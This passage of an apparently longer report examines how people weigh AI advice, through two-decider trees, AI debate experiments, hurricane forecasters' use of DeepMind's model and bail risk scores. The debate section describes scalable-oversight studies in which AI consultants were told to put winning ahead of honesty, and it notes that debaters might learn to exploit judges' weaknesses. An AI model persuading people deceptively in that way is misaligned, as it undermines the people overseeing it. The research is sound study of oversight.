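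The 47% also shows that people and AIs share errors, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. If their mistakes were independent, the second person would be as accurate on cases the AI gets wrong as on any others. In about 10% of all cases, the first person and the AI made the same mistake, and the tree accepts the wrong answer without consulting anyone else.

The tree needed a second person in 22% of cases in the dataset where the first person and the AI agreed most, and in 49% in the dataset where they agreed least. At those rates, an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year would need between 2,200 and 4,900 extra judgments. Part of the gain presumably comes from this extra labour and not from keeping the judgments separate, so it would be useful to compare the tree with giving the same extra hours to people who do see the advice. Berger and colleagues suggest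 using senior staff as second deciders, since they would see only the disputed cases. In five datasets that allowed the comparison, the tree was between 5.6 and 17 points ahead of ordinary AI advice when the second person was highly accurate, depending on how good the first person was. When the second person came from the least accurate third, the tree did slightly worse than ordinary advice.

Some of the deciders were professionals, including dermatologists and doctors who perform colonoscopies, which makes the results more relevant to expert work than results from crowdworkers alone. But none of the deciders in the data worked in a tree, where a second person decides if the first disagrees with the AI. An official who knows that a colleague will step in after a disagreement may take less care over the first decision. The colleague can infer that the first official and the AI disagreed,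 even if the file doesn't show which of them gave which answer. Disputed cases may also be harder to decide well when they arrive one after another, without easier cases in between.

The tree also has an advantage for people contesting a decision, which its accuracy figures don't measure. An ordinary case file doesn't show whether the official relied on the AI, but the tree requires her to give her own answer before she can see the AI's. If the agency keeps and discloses her answer, the person affected can find out whether she would have decided in his favour and whether the case went to someone else because of the AI's answer.

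## Experiments in which two AIs argue opposite sides

The AI advisers in the previous section gave answers, sometimes with reasons, but never replied to one another. In a debate, two AI advisers defend opposite answers, attack each other's arguments and try to persuade the person who decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the format in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, a problem known as scalable oversight. An official faces a smaller version of this problem when a recommendation rests on evidence she can't check herself.

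### Debate and consultancy

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran debates about COVID-19 in which the language model GPT-4o played both sides. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks do. Each debate went as follows:

1. The judge (the person deciding, as in the judge-advisor system) says whether she thinks the claim is true, and how confident she is on a scale from 0 to 100.
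2. One AI argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false. Both cite sources, which the judge cannot read for herself.
3. The judge questions either AI or points out a weakness.
4. The AIs and the judge repeat this exchange until they have completed three rounds.
5. The judge gives a final answer, a new confidence rating and her reasons.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer they have assigned to it. The judge can question this consultant but hears no opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues instructed the consultant to put winning ahead of complete honesty, so it defends a false claim as hard as a true one.

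The case for debate is that refuting a lie should be easier than telling one convincingly. A consultant that misdescribes a study of masks will probably get away with it, because the judge hasn't read the study. A debater has an opponent with the same sources and a reason to expose the error. The judge then decides which of two accounts holds up under criticism, which should be easier than researching masks from scratch. Hearing both sides may also counteract confirmation bias, since the judge can't just collect arguments for what she already believes.

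Debate fails if the judge can't tell a sound refutation from one that merely sounds confident. An AI that learns from many judges' verdicts might learn to exploit their weaknesses. The judge also can't learn anything from the fact that the debaters disagree, as they could from a split among independent advisers, because the researchers assign the sides and the debaters contradict each other as firmly on easy questions as on hard ones.

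*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early trials, which gave mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. Without such an advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

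### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate works on people who already hold strong views. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. They completed 448 sessions in each format, each lasting about 11 minutes.

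| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges' final accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report that the benefit was largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, and much smaller for sceptics, at 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and roughly half of the mainstream judges' 15.2 points comes from consultancy lowering their accuracy. When a consultant wrongly contradicted a mainstream judge's right answer, the judge kept that answer in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust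 official accounts are also harder to talk out of an answer, although a statistical test could not rule out that the two groups responded alike.

The sceptics' general beliefs also had little effect on their first answers, which were right almost as often as the mainstream judges'. Sessions that began with a wrong answer are better evidence of how debate affects mistaken people. After a debate, judges whose initial confidence was below 40 corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers, but those with confidence above 70 corrected only 33.3%. The confident judges corrected 41.9% after a consultancy, though this difference from debate may be due to chance. Debate was clearly better at protecting right answers, which confident judges abandoned in 13.1% of debates and 26.7% of consultancies.

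Some of debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy could come from how the researchers selected judges. All the debates came after the consultancies, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better at handling arguments. Their first answers, given before the arguments began, were hardly more accurate than those in the consultancies, but skill with arguments might not show at that stage.

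Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each participant a single session. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. In the pair on supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government supported exploratory research and gave up when it concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants first said whether they thought humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. Those who didn't would tend to find the false statement more plausible. This time the general belief did affect initial answers. In the main debate condition, 61.7% of the initial answers from people with the right general belief were correct, compared with 20.0% from people with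 the wrong one.

The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). It rose from 20.0% to 44.4% in the group with the mistaken general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% in the other group, though neither rise was statistically significant on its own.

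Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. That is about a third of those who were wrong and about a tenth of those who were right, so the debates do seem to have moved people towards the right answer, rather than just making them guess again, which would also improve the score of a group that starts below 50% on a two-way choice. The final score of 53 out of 92 was still poor. People flipping coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven, and most of those who began with the mistaken general belief were wrong at the end.

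Consultancy, in which the AI adviser was wrong half the time, did not improve the judgments of the 80 people who tried it. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after debate.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions by having a further 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was almost the same as the main group but not significantly better than chance. The researchers take the similarity as a sign that the benefit transfers, but without a significant result the evidence is weak.

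Combining several people's judgments helped more. When the researchers put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In another condition, participants discussed the question with one another after reading the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

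### When the AI is usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, since no agency would knowingly buy such a system. A more realistic comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues at Modulo Research, 2026) tested people who knew that their AI adviser was usually but not always right.

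In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, with two possible answers each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, chatted freely with the language model GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Before the chat, half also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of the four correctly.

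The people who only chatted were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI alone (75%). Those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the AI. There was no significant evidence that the arguments improved overall accuracy.

*Confirmation bias*, the longer account of this experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports that people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate when the AI's answer was wrong (p < 0.001), with no matching loss on the other questions. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. A planned test of whether reading both sides makes people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones found no such effect. The arguments may have made people more cautious about the AI in general. On average, people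 who only chatted moved towards the AI's answer by about the equivalent of going from 50% to 83% confidence, compared with 50% to 74% for those who read both arguments.

Few people caught the AI's errors by questioning it. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. The rest were mostly slips and lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues point out that a consistently wrong model would offer fewer contradictions to find.

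For their main experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, gave each 48 questions and allowed about 20 minutes of online research per question. All participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, the more capable model, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so the list didn't help and neither group beat the AI.

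Online research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because a search that could have exposed an error and didn't is evidence that there is none. But for the questions the AI got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the points on the list were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, so finding no contradiction after following the other points was weak evidence that the AI was right.

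Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods, not a debate with several rounds. They say they know of no published experiment in which any such method, including debate, gave human judges an advantage over open consultancy with a leading AI model. The results of Rahman and Carro do not show such an advantage, because their consultants argued for assigned answers.

### AI systems as judges

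An agency might want to save staff time by having another AI judge the debate. When Rahman and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, it was right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%. They then gave the AI judge personas based on the human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona.

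It is unclear why a description of somebody's age and politics should make a model more accurate. The personas did not make it judge more like the people they described. After debates, the AI judge agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Even if they made their mistakes independently, two judges with these accuracies would agree in about 61% of cases. Rahman and colleagues think such judges could help supervise advanced AI, but the improvement needs an explanation before an agency relies on it.

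Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results from AI judges. When the models had no persona or assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the models to hold a true or false general belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The paper's title is too strong, because some of the weaker models did correct their judgments.

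Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn, and those with a false belief held it only because of their instructions. The researchers also suggest that the gap in ability between debater and judge matters. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, and the small models may be too weak to follow them.

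The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the human results, because people presumably had the largest gap of all and still improved. The researchers call it tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and they note that humans and AI models differ in more than ability. Their instructions may also have made the results harder to interpret. They told the AI judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the first half.

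The leading models in this experiment were right 85% to 93% of the time before they read any debate, while human judges were right 57.6% of the time after reading one. On these questions, a person would have done much better by taking a leading model's answer than by judging a debate. Debate is meant for questions on which nobody knows whether to trust the AI, so this result doesn't refute the idea. But an agency that has measured its system's accuracy should compare debate with following the system's recommendations.

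### From factual claims to public decisions

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise the researchers could not have scored the judges. Carro and colleagues explain that a debate on a subjective question might change people's minds without improving their judgment. They say that studying such questions would require other measures, such as bias and fairness, and plan to do so in a separate paper. Rahman and colleagues also list the restriction to verifiable true-or-false claims as a limitation of their study.

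Public decisions often combine a factual question with one about values. In the case of the 24-year-old charged with burglary, the factual question is how likely he is to reoffend, and the question about values is how much risk justifies detaining someone who hasn't been convicted. A debate might help with the first, because evidence can expose a false claim about his record or reoffending rates. On the second, both debaters could be honest and still disagree, so neither would have the advantage that truth is supposed to give in a debate. The debate might still raise a consideration the judge had missed, but these experiments give no reason to think the more persuasive side would be the fairer one.

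Even on factual questions, persuasive debaters often left people with the wrong answer. Judges were wrong after 30% of the COVID-19 debates and 42% of the main science debates. Their confidence helps somewhat in spotting these mistakes. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read a debate and found that 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100. An agency could accept the confident judgments and review the rest, but it would have to review nearly three quarters of all judgments, and a quarter of those it accepted would still be wrong.

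Officials have some advantages over these participants. The COVID-19 judges could not read the sources, and the researchers had included misinformation to support the false answers. A court or an agency could insist on seeing every document that a debater cites. That should help, although Recchia's participants could search the internet for 20 minutes and still did no better than the AI. Spending eleven minutes checking a single yes-or-no claim may be acceptable in a criminal case, but it's hard to imagine in an office that handles thousands of benefit claims.

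Officials may also know which answer the AI favours. In the experiments by Rahman and Carro, the judges saw two debaters with assigned positions and had no official recommendation to defer to. If an agency's risk score has already labelled the 24-year-old "high risk", the debater arguing for that label starts with an advantage. Recchia and colleagues warn that expecting an AI to favour a particular answer could bias a judge in this way, and they call for experiments on whether oversight methods still work when it does.

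Debate doesn't remove shared errors either, since the same model argued both sides in these two experiments. If no record contained the 24-year-old's new job, neither debater could mention it, but his lawyer could. This is a strong reason to use such debates only alongside a hearing.

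## Hurricane forecasters choosing among competing models

Whenever a storm is active, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami choose between computer models that give conflicting predictions of where it will go and how strong it will become. Within days they learn how good their choice was. In 2025 they used AI models alongside the older ones in real-time forecasting for the first time. One of the AI models, from Google DeepMind, predicted storm tracks better than any other single model, but the Center continued to publish its own forecasts.

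### The official forecast and its advisers

The Center is responsible for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Every six hours it publishes an official forecast for each active storm, which gives the position of the storm's centre and the highest sustained wind at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Emergency managers use the forecast to decide whether to open shelters or order an evacuation. For US coasts, the Center also issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or a storm surge, and a warning about 36 hours before. Other governments issue their own warnings, guided by the Center's forecasts.

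The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes the two main kinds of model. Physics-based models, such as the American Global Forecast System (GFS), start from current conditions and solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes an enormous supercomputer. AI models start from the same conditions but apply relationships learned from decades of past weather. They run much faster, so it is easy to run one many times with small variations to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. DeepMind's ensemble has 50 members, and forecasters mostly use their average, the ensemble mean.

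The physics-based models usually finish too late for forecasters to use the current run. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's review of the 2025 season, gives the example of a forecast that starts from noon conditions and comes out at 3 p.m. The noon run of the GFS is not ready until about 4 p.m., so forecasters take the 6 a.m. run and shift it so that its noon position matches the storm's actual position. The Center scores these adjusted versions because they are what forecasters could have used.

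Forecasters can also use consensus forecasts, which combine the results of several models. The simplest kind is an average. A weighted consensus gives more influence to models with better records and is designed to correct their recurring errors. Of the consensus forecasts, the Center mentions the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA) most often in its explanations.

Suppose two models disagree about where a hurricane will be in three days. The first puts it 200 nautical miles east of a port and the second 100 nautical miles west of it. (A nautical mile is 1.15 ordinary miles, or 1.85 kilometres.) A simple average puts the storm 50 miles east of the port. Now suppose the first model has missed by 200 miles on average in the past and the second by 100. If the weights are inversely proportional to those errors, the first model gets one third and the second two thirds:

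⅓ × 200 + ⅔ × (−100) = 0

The weighted consensus puts the storm directly over the port. If the second model tends to place storms 30 miles too far west, the consensus first corrects that model's forecast to 70 miles west, and the result becomes ⅓ × 200 + ⅔ × (−70) = 20 miles east. HCCA also weights models and corrects their biases, but it uses more models and a more elaborate calculation.

Combining models cancels some of their independent errors, but it works less well when they predict two very different futures, such as a storm turning north or stalling. Suppose one of the two uncorrected forecasts is exactly right, and there is a two-in-three chance it is the second. Following the second model then gives an average error of ⅓ × 300 = 100 miles. The consensus over the port gives a larger average error, ⅓ × 200 + ⅔ × 100 = 133 miles, but it can miss by at most 200 miles, while the second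 model can miss by 300. A forecaster who fears one very large miss more than several moderate ones could reasonably choose the consensus.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, a week before it struck Jamaica. With every forecast, the National Hurricane Center publishes a numbered discussion, signed by the forecasters on duty, about which models they followed and why. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), forecasters Cangialosi and Bucci reported that the models disagreed about the storm's track. The GFS and a regional hurricane model called HWRF predicted that it would turn north-east, through a gap in the high pressure blocking its way, while other models predicted that it would stall or drift west.

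Cangialosi and Bucci then looked at the individual runs in the GFS, European and DeepMind ensembles, most of which kept Melissa in the Caribbean. They drew the official track between DeepMind's mean and HCCA. They expected slow strengthening, to 70 knots after five days, which would make Melissa a weak hurricane. (A knot is one nautical mile per hour.)

The next morning DeepMind's mean also turned north-east, like the GFS. In Discussion Number 5, the forecaster, Papin, judged that the GFS was an outlier and favoured the European model and others that moved the storm more slowly. But he placed the track slightly east of the European mean "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid" (GDMI is the Center's code for the DeepMind mean). The DeepMind mean thus influenced the official track without determining it, and an experiment with yes-or-no answers cannot measure this kind of partial reliance.

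That afternoon, in Discussion Number 6, Papin explained why the physics-based models were split. Winds at different heights were pushing Melissa's upper part away from its lower part. In the GFS and HWRF, the storm became upright and tall, so the high-altitude winds carried it north or north-east. In the European model and HAFS (a newer pair of regional models), it remained shallow and tilted and stayed below those winds. Aircraft flying into Melissa could measure the tilt, so forecasters could check which group of models was closer to reality. Papin favoured the models with a weak, shallow storm and again drew the track roughly between HCCA and DeepMind. That night, in Discussion Number 7, a different forecaster, Pasch, kept almost the same track, which now lay between HCCA and the simple consensus, somewhat west of DeepMind's.

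On 23 October DeepMind's mean track shifted from the north-eastern side of the range to the south-western side, close to the European model. The HAFS models shifted the opposite way. In Discussion Number 10, Papin moved the official track only slightly south, again blending HCCA and DeepMind. Melissa's winds had dropped to 40 knots, but all 50 DeepMind runs showed it becoming a major hurricane (Category 3 or above on the five-step scale). Papin forecast a peak of 125 knots (Category 4).

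By the morning of 25 October, Papin was disregarding the GFS entirely. He wrote in Discussion Number 17 that it had been too far east since the storm formed, and he gave weight to DeepMind's model and the European centre's AI model because they had been the season's best track guidance so far. About 40 of the 50 DeepMind runs now reached Category 5. Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty", and he forecast 135 knots, the highest value that still counts as Category 4. His forecast was nonetheless close to DeepMind's mean. That mean may have been Category 4 despite the 40 Category 5 runs because the runs peaked at different hours, which would make the mean lower than most of the individual peaks.

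Within about a day, the National Hurricane Center was forecasting a Category 5 landfall. By the evening of 26 October, it was forecasting a peak of 140 knots and noted that 48 of the 50 DeepMind runs reached that strength.

Melissa came ashore near New Hope in south-western Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, which ties the Atlantic record for strength at landfall. According to preliminary figures in Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the storm killed 45 people in Jamaica, 43 in Haiti and five elsewhere, and caused $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica.

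The Center's five-day track forecasts for Melissa were off by about 100 nautical miles on average, half its usual error. Reinhart reports that DeepMind's tracks were as good or slightly better, and that no other single model came close. On wind speed, the official forecast beat every model up to four days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) point out in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the Center gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, and that four days ahead it missed the landfall position by only about 11 nautical miles. Luck must have played some part in that, because the Center's average four-day error that year was ten times as large. A day later, its forecast had the storm inland while Melissa was still at sea.

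Not all AI models forecast Melissa well, though Hogsett says that "the AI models" homed in early on its likely track and intensity. In *Hurricane Melissa*, Magnusson and Prates of the European centre report that the centre's AI ensemble turned the storm north too early and missed its strengthening entirely. Some runs of the centre's physics-based ensemble predicted the rapid strengthening. Even DeepMind's model pointed towards Hispaniola for a time on 22 October, so forecasters who copied it that morning would have issued a worse track forecast for Jamaica.

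### The scores for 2025

After each season the Center compares every forecast with the "best track", its staff's reconstruction of each storm's position and strength. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. The table gives average track errors for the Atlantic in nautical miles. All figures in a row cover the same forecasts. The table omits the first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

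| Hours ahead | DeepMind | GFS | HCCA | Simple consensus | Official forecast | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 193 |
| 24 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 31.1 | 170 |
| 36 | 34.8 | 64.3 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 41.9 | 155 |
| 48 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 49.2 | 135 |
| 60 | 50.8 | 96.7 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 62.2 | 117 |
| 72 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 81.4 | 103 |
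| 96 | 111.7 | 221.3 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 113.9 | 78 |
| 120 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 168.5 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the Center from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" is accurate at 12 hours but understates the difference from 24 to 72 hours, when the model's errors were 15 to 18% smaller. Cangialosi and Papin both forecast Melissa, so they were partly evaluating their own forecasts, though they publish the figures readers need to judge for themselves. Up to four days ahead, the official forecast beat every model in the comparison except DeepMind's.

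To allow for the fact that some storms are harder than others, the Center converts errors into skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for tracks is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but not the surrounding weather. Its five-day error was 428.8 nautical miles. Measured against that error, the official forecast had a skill of 61%, DeepMind's model 60% and the GFS 16%.

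The results for intensity favour the forecasters more. The errors are averages in knots, again for the Atlantic, and the simple consensus is one for intensity.

| Hours ahead | DeepMind | GFS | HCCA | Simple consensus | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 24 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 36 | 11.2 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| 48 | 12.3 | 20.2 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 13.1 |
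| 60 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 14.1 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 25.8 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| 96 | 17.3 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| 120 | 21.9 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 20.4 |

DeepMind's model was a little better from 36 to 60 hours, and the official forecast was as good or better at every other time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast had smaller intensity errors than DeepMind's model throughout. DeepMind's advantage in forecasting tracks there was largest at long range. Its average track error was 56.7 nautical miles at four days, compared with 77.8 for the official forecast, and 87.3 at five days, compared with 111.9.

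The longer-range figures rest on few storms. The 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts are not independent, because forecasters issue a new one every six hours for the same storm, and a model that is wrong about a storm in the morning is often still wrong that afternoon. The GFS forecasts for Melissa were too far east for days, which probably explains part of the model's poor average.

The GFS performed poorly in 2025, yet the official track errors were below their five-year average at every lead time. The official forecast usually suffers when the GFS has a bad season, according to a forecaster writing in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The article gives DeepMind's model much of the credit for the low errors. The timing is consistent with this, as are the forecast discussions for Hurricane Melissa, in which forecasters repeatedly favored DeepMind's model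 over the GFS. But forecasters could also use the European model and HCCA, which were both far more accurate than the GFS that year.

The Center evaluates its forecasts after the season ends at the end of November, so verified scores for 2026 do not exist yet and any ranking of the models is preliminary. The Center did use its recent errors to update the cone on its maps for 2026, which shows where a storm's centre will probably go. The cone consists of circles large enough to contain two thirds of the official forecast errors of the past five years. The radius of the five-day Atlantic circle shrank from 213 to 200 nautical miles.

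It also planned to review which models go into its consensus forecasts. If HCCA includes DeepMind's model, a forecaster who blends HCCA with DeepMind's mean, as Papin did, counts that model twice.

### Why forecasters did not copy the best model

When the 2025 season began, nobody could know that DeepMind's model would perform best. Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a time of learning what the new models could do and building trust in them. A good record also does not guarantee that a model will do well in a given season or storm. The GFS was average at predicting Atlantic tracks over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, but among the worst in 2025 alone. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* notes that the GFS predicted Hurricane Humberto's track well, only weeks before it failed on Melissa. By late October, the DeepMind model's short record was a weaker reason for caution,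 and Papin was already citing the season's results in its favour.

Forecasters also try to avoid forecasts that swing back and forth. An island that prepares on Wednesday, stands down on Thursday and starts again on Friday wastes money, and its residents may stop listening. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the GFS, the European model or HCCA. That comparison leaves out DeepMind's model, but the jump on 23 October suggests that copying DeepMind would sometimes have made the official forecasts less steady.

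Keeping a forecast close to the previous one can prolong an error. On 22 October Papin raised the intensity forecast for Melissa but kept it below HCCA's, citing continuity with the previous forecast. He predicted 105 knots for midday on 27 October (UTC), and three days later he predicted 135 for the same hour. When successive forecasts keep moving in one direction, forecasters have probably been adjusting too slowly. One storm can't show that they do this habitually, but the Center's five-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were on average 8.8 knots too low.

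Another risk is that a model will fail and nobody will see why. Papin could say what had to be true of Melissa for the GFS forecast to be right, and an aircraft could check. He traced the HAFS models' shift on 23 October to a new centre that had formed overnight, but offered no cause for the much larger jump in DeepMind's forecast. Hogsett lists the need to understand why an AI model produced its result among the technology's drawbacks, and expects research to give a fuller answer in a few years. The difficulty of explaining AI forecasts is a good reason for care with storms unlike any in the past records, but a weaker reason to prefer physics-based models in general, since the GFS was wrong about Melissa for days even though its forecasts could be explained.

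Finally, the Center answers for the forecast. Hogsett argues that without experts to weigh the models and explain the risk, lives and property would be in greater danger. Nobody has run the Center without forecasters, so the scores can't test this directly. The nearest evidence comes from rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, which can turn a storm that people were prepared to sit out into one they should have fled. The Center measures success at predicting it with this index:

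critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

For example, six correct predictions, four misses and two false alarms would give an index of 6 / 12 = 0.5. For the 2025 storms that intensified rapidly, the official forecast had a higher index than any of the models available at the time, including DeepMind's. In their preview, Cangialosi and colleagues credit better regional models and the new AI ensembles with giving forecasters the confidence to predict rapid intensification.

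The scores therefore support the caution about intensity, but not about tracks one to three days ahead. Copying DeepMind's intensity forecasts would have improved accuracy almost not at all, and would have reduced it somewhat for the most dangerous storms. Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but this was not true of track forecasts in 2025.

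Forecasters could have improved their track forecasts without relying entirely on DeepMind. The midpoint between two forecast positions is never further from the storm than the average of their two errors. At 72 hours, DeepMind's average error was 66.5 nautical miles and HCCA's was 87.4, so a forecaster who always took the midpoint would have missed by at most 77.0 on average, compared with 81.4 for the official forecast. The same calculation shows that the midpoint would have been more accurate than the official forecast at every lead time in the Atlantic except four days, where the result is inconclusive.

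This rule is easy to choose in hindsight, though it is close to what Papin said he did for much of Melissa. It would also have carried half of each jump in DeepMind's forecasts into its own forecasts. Losing at least four nautical miles of accuracy at three days may be worth accepting for steadier forecasts, and the loss is small compared with the cone, whose three-day circle for 2026 has a radius of 95 nautical miles. The forecasters would have done better on average by copying one adviser, as would many participants in the experiments with decision trees, but unlike those participants, they did better than nearly all their other advisers.

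### Scores and published reasons

Forecasters' choices can be checked because a storm takes the same path whatever the Center predicts. Both the model they followed and the one they rejected can be scored, usually within five days. No such check is possible when a defendant is detained. The Center's forecasters receive hundreds of these results in a season. In June they had little evidence about DeepMind's model, but by October they cited its results as a reason for moving the official track.

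Forecasters also publish their reasons four times a day, under their own names, before anybody knows the outcome. An outsider can see that Papin held back from forecasting Category 5 on 25 October and judge whether "track uncertainty" was a good reason. Case files in courts and welfare offices seldom allow this. The discussions are short and written in a hurry, so they are not always clear. In Discussion Number 17, Papin put the AI models at the southern and western end of the range, but then described his track as slightly on the eastern side to give them credence. He may have meant the western side, or a later part of the track.

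The scores also cover only part of the Center's responsibilities. They measure errors in distance and wind speed, so a 50-mile error over open water counts the same as one that predicts the worst winds for the wrong town. They don't measure whether people in Jamaica heard the forecast in time, believed it and had somewhere to go.

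## Bail judges who may overrule a risk score

American bail judges decide within minutes, often with a risk score to consult. Unlike hurricane forecasters, they never learn whether many of their decisions were right. Researchers can still estimate whether judges improve on the score when they overrule it. Two of the main studies seem to contradict each other, largely because their definitions of a good decision differ.

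### From arrest to recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. She can release him on his promise to return, with or without conditions such as regular check-ins. She can also demand cash bail, a deposit he must pay to go free and may lose if he breaks the rules, or she can detain him outright. The purpose of bail is to prevent "pretrial misconduct" (missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime), not to punish the defendant.

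A pretrial risk score predicts such misconduct. Most of these scores are simple sums of points with weights from traditional statistics, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions. It cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools, whose area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given a random pair of defendants, one who went on to commit misconduct and one who didn't, a tool in this range scores the first higher about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

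*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region that has used a risk score since the mid-2000s. The inputs include the defendant's age, age at first arrest, earlier convictions, current and pending charges, and whether he is already on parole, probation or pretrial release. The program adds up points for these inputs and produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A fixed rule then turns the scores into a recommendation. Release without conditions is recommended for the lowest scores (25% of cases), and release with check-ins by phone (11%) or in person (48%) for moderate scores. Detention is recommended for any defendant with a new-arrest score of 6 (16%).

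The cut-off is a policy choice about how to act on the predicted risk. The city could have recommended detention from a score of 5 upwards without changing its prediction about anyone.

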